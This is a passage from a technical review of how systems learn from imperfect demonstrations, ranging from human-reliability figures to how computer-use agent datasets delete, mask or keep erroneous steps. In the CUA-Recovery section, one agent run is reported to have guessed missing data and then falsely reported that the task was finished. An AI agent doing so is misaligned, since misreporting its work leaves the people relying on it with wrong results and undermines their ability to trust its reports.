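| Moderate (14.3%) | 0.16 | 0.00051 | 92 to 1 |
| High (50%) | 0.51 | 0.0052 | 9 to 1 |
| Complete (100%) | 1 | 0.02 | 2.4 to 1 |

With complete dependence, three recordings are worth no more than one.

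It is hard to say which row applies to an office. Yang and Park note that the handbook gave no documented basis for its percentages, although engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Their own preliminary estimates come from students operating a simplified reactor simulator. Eight pairs of actions had degrees of dependence between 20% and 100%, but each estimate rests on one or two students who failed both actions. Some of these students may have misunderstood the procedure, in which case the formula counts their mistake as part of the dependence. THERP also deals with different actions in a single sequence. Recordings made on different days probably depend on each other less than recordings made in a row, so a learner should learn more from three of them.

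### Steps that change and steps that stay

Comparing recordings can also show which steps of a task are unnecessary. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) tested whether preschool children make such comparisons. With each child, an adult said she didn't know how to make a toy play music, then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. The child then took a turn.

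For one group of children, the same three actions came before the music every time. For another group, the first action varied but the last two were the same whenever music played, and sequences without that pair produced no music. A further group heard music after every sequence, and the sequences shared only their final action. Each group had 27 children.

| What came before the music | Child did all three actions | Last two only | Last one only | Something else |
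|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three actions | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A varying action, then the same two | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Two varying actions, then the same one | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| A varying action, then the same two, shown by a "teacher" | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children left out the opening action after seeing it vary, although nobody had shown them the last two actions alone. The final row comes from a second experiment, in which the adult said she knew how the toy worked and would show the child. None of those children shortened the sequence. Their caution is reasonable, since a teacher who knew that two actions were enough would have little reason to keep adding a third.

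A learner that regards its demonstrators as experts could become too cautious in the same way. If it assumes that experts choose every action for a purpose, it will look for a purpose in their slips too.

### Lining up recordings from several people

Matching actions across demonstrations is easy when each consists of three actions on a toy. It is harder in office work, where one person's ninth action may match another's fourteenth because someone took a detour or started from different settings. *Sheepdog* (Lau, Bergman and colleagues, 2004) addressed this problem for technical support, where the right steps depend on how each computer is set up. A version space, which keeps only the procedures consistent with every recording, would be empty as soon as one recording contradicted the rest, so *Sheepdog* used a statistical model that tolerates bad steps.

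The model is a hidden Markov model, in which a process moves through a series of steps that an observer can't see directly. Here, the hidden steps are the steps of the procedure and the observer sees only the user's actions. In the version that Lau and colleagues used, both the next step and the action also depend on what is on the screen:

$$X_t \sim P(X_t \mid X_{t-1}, S_t), \qquad A_t \sim P(A_t \mid X_t, S_t)$$

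$X_t$ is the hidden step at time $t$, $S_t$ is the content of the active window and $A_t$ is the action. Sheepdog first assigns the recorded actions to steps at random. It learns from this assignment which action and which next step tend to follow from each step and window content, then uses this to reassign the actions. It repeats these two stages until the assignment stops changing.

Sheepdog does not delete extra actions, such as opening a window and closing it again. Lau and colleagues relied on aligning the recordings to outweigh them, since a pointless detour in one recording has no counterpart in the others. Similarly, if one recording omits a step that most people performed when the screen looked a certain way, the model will still predict that step there. But the model also allows procedures to branch, so it may treat the omission as a legitimate branch if the screen happened to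 look different in that recording.

The training data came from eleven researchers and interns, who followed five pages of printed instructions for correcting a laptop's network settings. Each person started with a different configuration. A novice confused two technical terms. Some experts wrongly assumed that a laptop was using a certain type of network address and had to go back. People often missed passages that applied only under certain conditions, and several never reached the right settings. Of the 182 different actions in the recordings, 110 occurred only once.

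One of the researchers then recorded the procedure correctly from all eleven starting points, and Sheepdog had to predict each action. It was right 73% of the time on average, compared with 4% for a program that always predicted the most common action. A model trained on these correct recordings scored 96%, but it was tested on the same recordings. So Sheepdog recovered much of the procedure from eleven recordings that all contained wrong or unnecessary actions. It still predicted six or seven of the roughly 23 actions in each run wrongly, which is tolerable only because a person supervises the playback. Lau and colleagues give no separate figures for extra and missing steps.

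### When everyone makes the same error

Lau and colleagues trace eight of Sheepdog's 72 wrong predictions to unclear instructions, which had led several participants and the expert to do the wrong thing. A majority vote across demonstrations can't remove an error that most of them contain.

If three clerks each had an independent 5% chance of learning the wrong filing rule, the chance that all three learned it would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If they learned the job from the same colleague, that chance could be close to 5%, about 400 times as high.

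Separate training doesn't guarantee independence either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) tested whether a computer system can run several separately written programs and trust the majority. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. The programs were very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input much more often than chance would predict.

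The rates appear in a later article by Knight and Leveson, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, at least two programs in a group of three would fail together on about 1.5 inputs in a million. The actual rate was about 40 in a million. Critics blamed the shared failures on a casual programming process, and Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA study using a more closely controlled method had also rejected independence.

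The students' programs often failed on the same inputs, through faults that looked unrelated, because those inputs were harder to handle. Late invoices may be similarly hard for clerks, who could put them in the same wrong folder for quite different reasons. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such joint failures. A learner should therefore not expect much extra protection against shared errors from watching clerks in two slightly different offices.

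Disagreement between demonstrations can be more useful than agreement. If one clerk always files late invoices under "April" and another always files them under "March", both clerks are consistent, so they probably believe different rules apply and slips are an unlikely explanation. The learner can't determine which clerk is right, but the disagreement shows which invoices to ask the firm about.

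### A simple policy close to what people showed

A version of this problem arises in robot learning, where no two demonstrations are identical. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) give the example of a person who teaches a robot arm to play air hockey and sometimes misses the puck. Ordinary behavioural cloning copies the misses along with the hits. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that the person had one simple policy in mind and that each recorded action may be slightly off.

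For every recorded action $a$ in a state $s$, Counter-BC considers a set $C(s,a)$ of actions within a distance $\Delta$ of it. It then trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)} -\hat\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s)$$

where $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the policy's own probability for each nearby action, rescaled so that the probabilities within the set add up to 1. In practice, the program samples the nearby actions once. In each round of training, it checks which of them the policy already favours and adjusts the policy to favour those more strongly.

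The loss is low when the policy confidently picks any action in the set, even one the person didn't perform. A neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar states, so this freedom lets it learn a smooth rule, such as moving to meet the puck every time. The method is ordinary cloning when $\Delta$ is 0, but if $\Delta$ is very large, the person's actions no longer constrain the policy. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 for actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, with larger values for less skilled teachers.

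Twenty people provided demonstrations for three simulated tasks and the air hockey robot. Sagheb and Losey also used an existing set of 300 demonstrations in which six people moved a can with a robot arm. Counter-BC improved on ordinary cloning by 10% at driving through an intersection, 21% at moving the can, 39% at balancing a pole and 2,370% at car racing. The last figure is so large presumably because ordinary cloning had learned almost nothing at that task.

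For air hockey, the researchers trained each method from scratch 50 times, on 10 to 160 seconds of play. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than ordinary cloning and two methods designed for imperfect demonstrations (p < 0.001 for each), and took less time per hit.

The method did not always do best when the errors were artificial. One simulated teacher usually performed the best action but occasionally made a random error, much like a person who slips. With this teacher, a rival method that favours the most common actions sometimes did better. When the right action is also the usual one, a learner may not need to imagine alternatives.

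### A demonstrator who is consistently wrong

All these tests used errors that varied or people who shared the right goal. Suppose instead that the right action in some state is 0 and a mistaken demonstrator always performs 0.3. With $\Delta$ at 0.4, the nearby actions run from −0.1 to 0.7. This range includes the right action, but the loss doesn't favour it over 0.3, because always performing 0.3 is simple and consistent. If the demonstrator always performs 0.5, the range no longer includes the right action, and the loss penalises the robot for choosing it.

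Correct demonstrations from other people help less than one might hope. Suppose half the demonstrators perform 0 and the mistaken half perform 0.6. Their sets overlap between 0.2 and 0.4, so a robot that always performs 0.3 can satisfy both groups with an action that nobody demonstrated or wanted. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that the method needs teachers with a common intent, and suggest separating the recordings by intent before training when the teachers' goals differ. Mistaken teachers are harder to separate because they have the same goal as the others.

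In the office example, Counter-BC might handle the click on "Delete" well if it treated clicks as positions on the screen, because "Save attachment" is only a few millimetres away and other recordings show clicks there. But if every clerk had learned the wrong rule, Counter-BC would not change "April" to "March", even with the two folders side by side, because the recordings would already agree. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a preference for simplicity is not enough. It removes errors that make behaviour complicated, but filing every invoice by date of arrival is as simple as filing it by the printed date.

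## Recorded computer work used to train agents: delete, mask or keep the errors

Comparing recordings works only if several people have done the same task. Developers of computer-use agents (AI models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard) rarely have such recordings. They train the agents on thousands of recordings of different tasks, so they often have to judge an error from the one recording that contains it.

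In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 recordings, to train a family of agents called OpenCUA. People installed a recorder on their own Windows, macOS or Ubuntu computers. It captured the screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked, and they could review and edit each recording before submitting it with a description of the task. Software then merged thousands of small events into an average of 18.6 actions per recording. It kept only the start and end of each mouse movement, discarding the jerky path that can distinguish an accidental click from a deliberate one.

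### Why AgentNet keeps faulty steps

Earlier projects had required "gold" demonstrations in which every step was correct. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because an agent that sees only faultless work has no chance to learn to notice errors or recover from them. They also wanted people to work naturally, with few restrictions, so that they could collect recordings on a large scale. In their view, errors in a recording do no harm as long as they are identified.

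They gave this job to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which processed each recording in several roles:

1. As the "reflector", it compares the screenshots from before and after an action and checks the action against them. It judges whether the step was correct and whether it was needed.
2. If the step was wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why, and training ignores that step. If the step was right, the reflector describes what changed on the screen.
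3. As the "generator", it writes the reasoning that the agent should learn to produce before each action. It can use the earlier actions and reflections, so the reasoning for a later step can refer to an error and explain how the next action repairs it.
4. As the "summarizer", it rewrites a vague task description as a precise goal and scores the whole recording.

Ignoring a faulty step as a training target while leaving it in the history is called masking. In a simplified form, training minimises

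$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, h_t, s_t)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $s_t$ is the current screen, $h_t$ is the history and $a_t$ is the recorded action with its reasoning. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for a faulty step and 1 for any other. The faulty action adds nothing to the sum at its own step, but it is still part of $h_t$ at later steps.

The start of the clerk's first recording shows how masking differs from the alternatives.

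| Policy | Actions the agent learns to produce | History before "Save attachment" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the error and its repair | Open email; save attachment | Open email |
| Mask the error | Open email; undo; save attachment | Open email; click "Delete"; undo |
| Imitate everything | Open email; click "Delete"; undo; save attachment | Open email; click "Delete"; undo |

The reflector should easily catch the click on "Delete", because the email disappears when the task was to file its attachment. The choice of the "April" folder is much harder to catch, because the file appears in the folder the clerk chose and neither screenshot looks wrong unless the task description gives the firm's rule. The forgotten tick involves no action, so there is no pair of screenshots to compare.

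The summarizer might even write the mistake into the goal, turning "file this invoice" into "save the invoice in the April folder". This would do little harm to an agent learning to operate the software, because the recording does show how to carry out that instruction. But it would not help an agent that has to learn where the firm keeps its invoices.

### What the reflection step added

To test the new reasoning, Wang and colleagues trained the same small model twice on about 17,000 recordings, once with detailed reasoning that included reflections and once with shorter reasoning in the style of Aguvis, an earlier system. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software, the version trained on detailed reasoning completed 15.3% of tasks, compared with 11.5% for the other.

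They suggest that the agent had become better at correcting itself. This is plausible, but the detailed reasoning also contained more planning and more notes about earlier steps, either of which could have helped. The comparison doesn't show how masking performs against deleting the errors or imitating them. A direct test would keep the style of reasoning the same and change only the treatment of faulty steps.

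In one test run, an OpenCUA agent recovered from an error. It had to install a browser extension saved on the computer, but went to the online store and reached a sign-in page. It reasoned that signing in might be unnecessary, went back and eventually found the right menu. In other runs, agents inserted text one character away from the right place and judged the result correct, or kept repeating an action that had no effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that their agents often lack a reliable way to undo an error and try again.

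### The best case for each policy

Deleting the error and its repair makes sense when the learner needs a short, dependable procedure, as in programming by demonstration. There, a stack of undone steps is often enough to find what to cut. Deletion works best if the repair restores the earlier screen exactly. If someone deletes a message by mistake and undoing this leaves a "message restored" notice on the screen, the cleaned recording will contain a notice that no earlier step explains. The larger drawback is that the agent gets no examples of what to do after an error.

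Deletion is also attractive when one recording will be used to make many others. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 168 successful runs, one for each of 168 tasks. Strong agents produced the runs, and people checked them and discarded any with obvious detours, redundant actions or harmful side effects. An agent then branched off from points along these runs to do new tasks, which gave 1,777 successful runs, or about ten for each original. A detour near the start of an original would have been copied into most of the runs that branched from it.

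Masking suits errors that the demonstrator noticed and repaired, if the agent is likely to get into similar trouble. It depends on the steps being labelled correctly. For example, a reflector might wrongly label the clerk's sorting of the register as redundant because the clerk undid it after looking up the last reference number. Masking the sort does less damage than deleting it, because the sort stays in the history and shows where the number came from. But the agent isn't trained to sort the register, so it may not know how to find the number when it works alone.

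Imitating everything requires no labels, but the agent can learn to make the errors too. If it copies people who err on 2% of steps, and samples its actions from the learned probabilities, it will make at least one error in about 31% of tasks of AgentNet's average length, 18.6 steps ($1 - 0.98^{18.6}$). If it always picks the most probable action instead, it will avoid rare slips but still make errors that most clerks make, such as choosing "April".

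The classic case for keeping everything is an older robot study, *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN* (Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers wanted disabled people to be able to teach robots household tasks, and expected their demonstrations to be imperfect. One person used a mouse and keyboard to control a simulated gripper, giving 650 demonstrations of putting a box on a shelf and 1,614 of pushing a box into a marked area. Sometimes the gripper missed the box, dropped it or pushed it too far, and the person tried to correct the error. The researchers trained on all the demonstrations, including some that ended in failure.

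The trained controller put the box on the shelf in all 20 simulated attempts and pushed it into place in 95%. On a physical robot, with a different gripper and friction, the rates were 80% and 60%. The robot often recovered when something went wrong. For example, if the gripper missed the corner of the box, the robot tried again closer to the centre. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues credit the imperfect demonstrations, but they did not train a second controller on clean ones, so the study cannot show how much the errors contributed.

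Errors in these tasks were also unusually easy to recover from. When the gripper failed to pick up a box, the box was still on the table, so recovering mostly meant repeating a movement that the controller had already learned from thousands of positions. In an office program, by contrast, an accidental click can open a different window, where the actions needed to recover have little in common with the original task.

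### Checking the steps of an agent's run

Recent projects often train agents on runs by other agents, which cost less than human recordings. These runs also contain errors, which developers handle with forms of masking.

For each step after a branch point, Wei and colleagues use a model to check whether the action was reasonable for the task and whether it matches the change on the screen. If the step fails, they exclude it from the training targets, but they keep later steps that pass, including those that correct the error. They also check the steps before the branch point separately for each new task, because opening a report may be useful for emailing it but pointless for changing the wallpaper.

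To test both checks together, they trained three models with and without them.

| Model | With the checks | Without the checks | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.56% | 19.15% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.94% | 7.01% | 2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 7.01% | 6.54% | 1 |

The differences in the last column are based on the percentages, which correspond to a test set of 214 OSWorld tasks. All three models did better with the checks, but a few lucky runs could explain gains this small. The unfiltered version also used a simpler method of writing the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out faulty steps.

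*ANCHOR* handles an error in another way, by changing the task. If an agent clicks "Font 19" when the instruction said "Font 20", a model can change the instruction to "Font 19". This is reasonable for an invented task, since nobody needed the text in size 20. With a human demonstrator it would be a serious misinterpretation, because it treats every slip as something the person wanted.

The SeerRay Team's *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower check, used in training a phone agent. A program looks for actions, or short groups of actions, that an agent repeated several times in a row, and removes the repeats from the training targets but leaves them in the history. If the agent then goes back or tries another route, that step remains a target. The new agent therefore learns to try something else after several failed taps, without learning to make the failed taps.

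This check doesn't depend on why the agent repeated itself, which might have been because a page was slow to load. But it can't detect an error that happens only once. The check in *ANCHOR* can flag any single action, though it may miss a sensible-looking action based on a wrong assumption.

The SeerRay Team instead has a person replay a failed run, find the first important error and supply the right action with a reason. The corrected action becomes the training target at that point. The team concentrates on the first error because most later ones follow from it. It also keeps the wrong action as history for demonstrations of recovery. When an agent's steps score badly several times in a row, a stronger model takes over and shows how to recover.

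### Human slips and agents' mistakes

Masking a person's errors is most useful if the agent will make similar ones. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human errors with agent errors. They labelled the errors in 100 human recordings sampled from AgentNet and in 619 failed runs by six agents on long office tasks. For each failed run, they looked for the root cause, the earliest wrong action that the agent never undid.

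| | AgentNet recordings | Agents' failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Execution errors, such as a misclick or a typing error | 84.3% | 19.1% |
| Planning and perception errors | – | 57.3% |
| Stopping too early or running out of steps | – | 23.5% |
| Delay before the error shows | At most one step | Median of 17 steps |

In one failed run, an agent had to order a trophy for each award category in a document. It counted nine categories instead of ten and ordered nine trophies. On a different task, the same agent opened a 2023 tax return instead of the 2024 one. In a third run, an agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3 and carried on as if it knew the usual order. The error showed only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

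These categories only roughly match the distinction between slips and mistakes. Choosing the wrong button because one misunderstands what it does is a mistake in Reason's sense, but Hu and colleagues count it as an execution error. In another of their execution errors, an agent clicked everything it meant to click but created five events in the computer's own calendar when the task required a shared online one.

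The two samples also differ in ways that probably exaggerate the contrast. The agents' errors come only from failed runs and exclude anything the agent undid, whereas the human recordings include slips that people repaired immediately. If agents also repair most of their misclicks, the sample misses them, just as incident reports miss the slips that pilots catch at once. AgentNet's reflector compares only neighbouring screenshots, so it can't register an error that shows up ten steps later. The figure of one step therefore partly reflects how errors were detected. AgentNet probably also contains human planning mistakes that nobody has labelled.

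Even so, the agents' long delays are a problem for training on human slips. Someone who clicks the wrong menu and closes it demonstrates the useful habit of checking the result of each action and reversing it if it is wrong. This should help with misclicks and actions that have no effect. It doesn't show an agent how to question a number it read 17 steps ago, return to the document and correct everything that depended on that number. In AgentNet, 17 steps is almost the length of a whole recording. By default, OpenCUA agents see only the three latest screenshots, so the evidence of an error that old remains only in the agent's short descriptions of its actions.

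The results for OpenCUA-72B, the largest OpenCUA agent, fit this account. Hu and colleagues let each agent resume its own failed runs at points up to 25 steps after the root cause, without telling it that anything was wrong. OpenCUA-72B recognised 14% to 26% of its earlier errors, depending on where it resumed, but almost never went on to complete the task. Kimi-K3, a far more capable agent, recognised 8% to 19% of its own errors. OpenCUA-72B's training may have taught it to notice errors better than to fix them, although the two agents faced different errors and had different tools.

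Recognising an error made surprisingly little difference. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it did not. Many agents remarked on a problem but then left the wrong data in place or corrected only some of the error's effects.

### Training on recoveries from an agent's own errors

Hu and colleagues also built training data from the agents' failures. They stopped a failed run at or after the root cause and asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to finish the task, with a hint about which step was wrong. If Qwen failed repeatedly, they made the hints more specific, and as a last resort a teacher model took over. They kept a continuation only if a program confirmed that the task was complete. They then removed the hint and trained Qwen on the result.

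As in masking, the history contains the error, and the model learns to produce only what comes afterwards. Here the history may contain many further steps built on the error, whereas a human recording usually shows a repair soon after the slip.

The training set had 8,577 recoveries, averaging 60 steps each. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks.

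| Training data | Noticed the earlier error | Completed the task after the error | Completed a task from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The error columns are averages over six stopping points in the original model's failed runs.

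Training on recoveries helped much more than training on successful runs, even when the new task contained no inherited error. Recoveries also helped more on web tasks outside the training environment, where they raised success from 24.1% to 34.9%, compared with 28.4% for successful runs. An agent makes errors of its own on almost any long task, so practice in repairing them should help with ordinary work. Part of the gain may also come from the teacher model, which supplied recoveries that Qwen could not produce.

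Complete recovery remained rare, however. When the trained model resumed Qwen's failed runs 20 or more steps after the root cause, it completed none of the tasks, though it met more of their requirements than before.

The results favour collecting errors from the agent that will learn from them, or a similar one. The experiment did not test training on the same amount of human repair, so it doesn't show that human slips are worthless. Human recordings could be more useful if they covered longer work. A bookkeeper who finds a missing invoice in May, traces it to the April folder and corrects the register demonstrates the kind of recovery that the agents lack.

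### An assistant that learns from one screen recording

Some assistants use a recording as instructions for a particular job instead of as training data. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that can watch a person or another agent perform a task and then do the same task or a related one. The agent turns the recording into a list of subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and a written description of the actions. It follows this list only as far as it fits what is on the screen, and can skip unnecessary steps and make a new plan.

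The description of this design and of how Tencent prepares human recordings for training gives no rule for a step that the demonstrator undid. A model checks whether each action in the training recordings matches the visible change and whether the person completed the task. Software repairs badly timed screenshots, and a teacher model adds reasoning but is not allowed to change the person's actions. A click on "Delete" followed by "Undo" would pass a check that only compares actions with their effects, because both clicks have their expected effects.

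UI-Mate treats errors more explicitly in an optional part of its training, where the agent practises by itself and a teacher model labels the steps of its attempts. In failed attempts, the training penalises steps that introduced an error and later steps that failed to correct it. In successful attempts, it gives extra weight to steps that recovered from an error. Masking an error only avoids rewarding it. The teacher's labels depend on a program that can tell whether the task succeeded, and recordings of people's office work usually don't come with one.

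One demonstration raised UI-Mate's rate of complete success on 33 long office tasks from 17.2% to 35.4%. But these demonstrations were successful runs of the same tasks by a strong agent, so the result is weak evidence of how well UI-Mate handles a person's errors.

Its design should tolerate a repaired slip. If the clerk's subtask is to save the attachment, and the test checks whether the file is in the folder, the agent can pass without repeating the clerk's slip of clicking "Delete". The same test would preserve the clerk's mistake of choosing the "April" folder, because the folder name comes from the recording.
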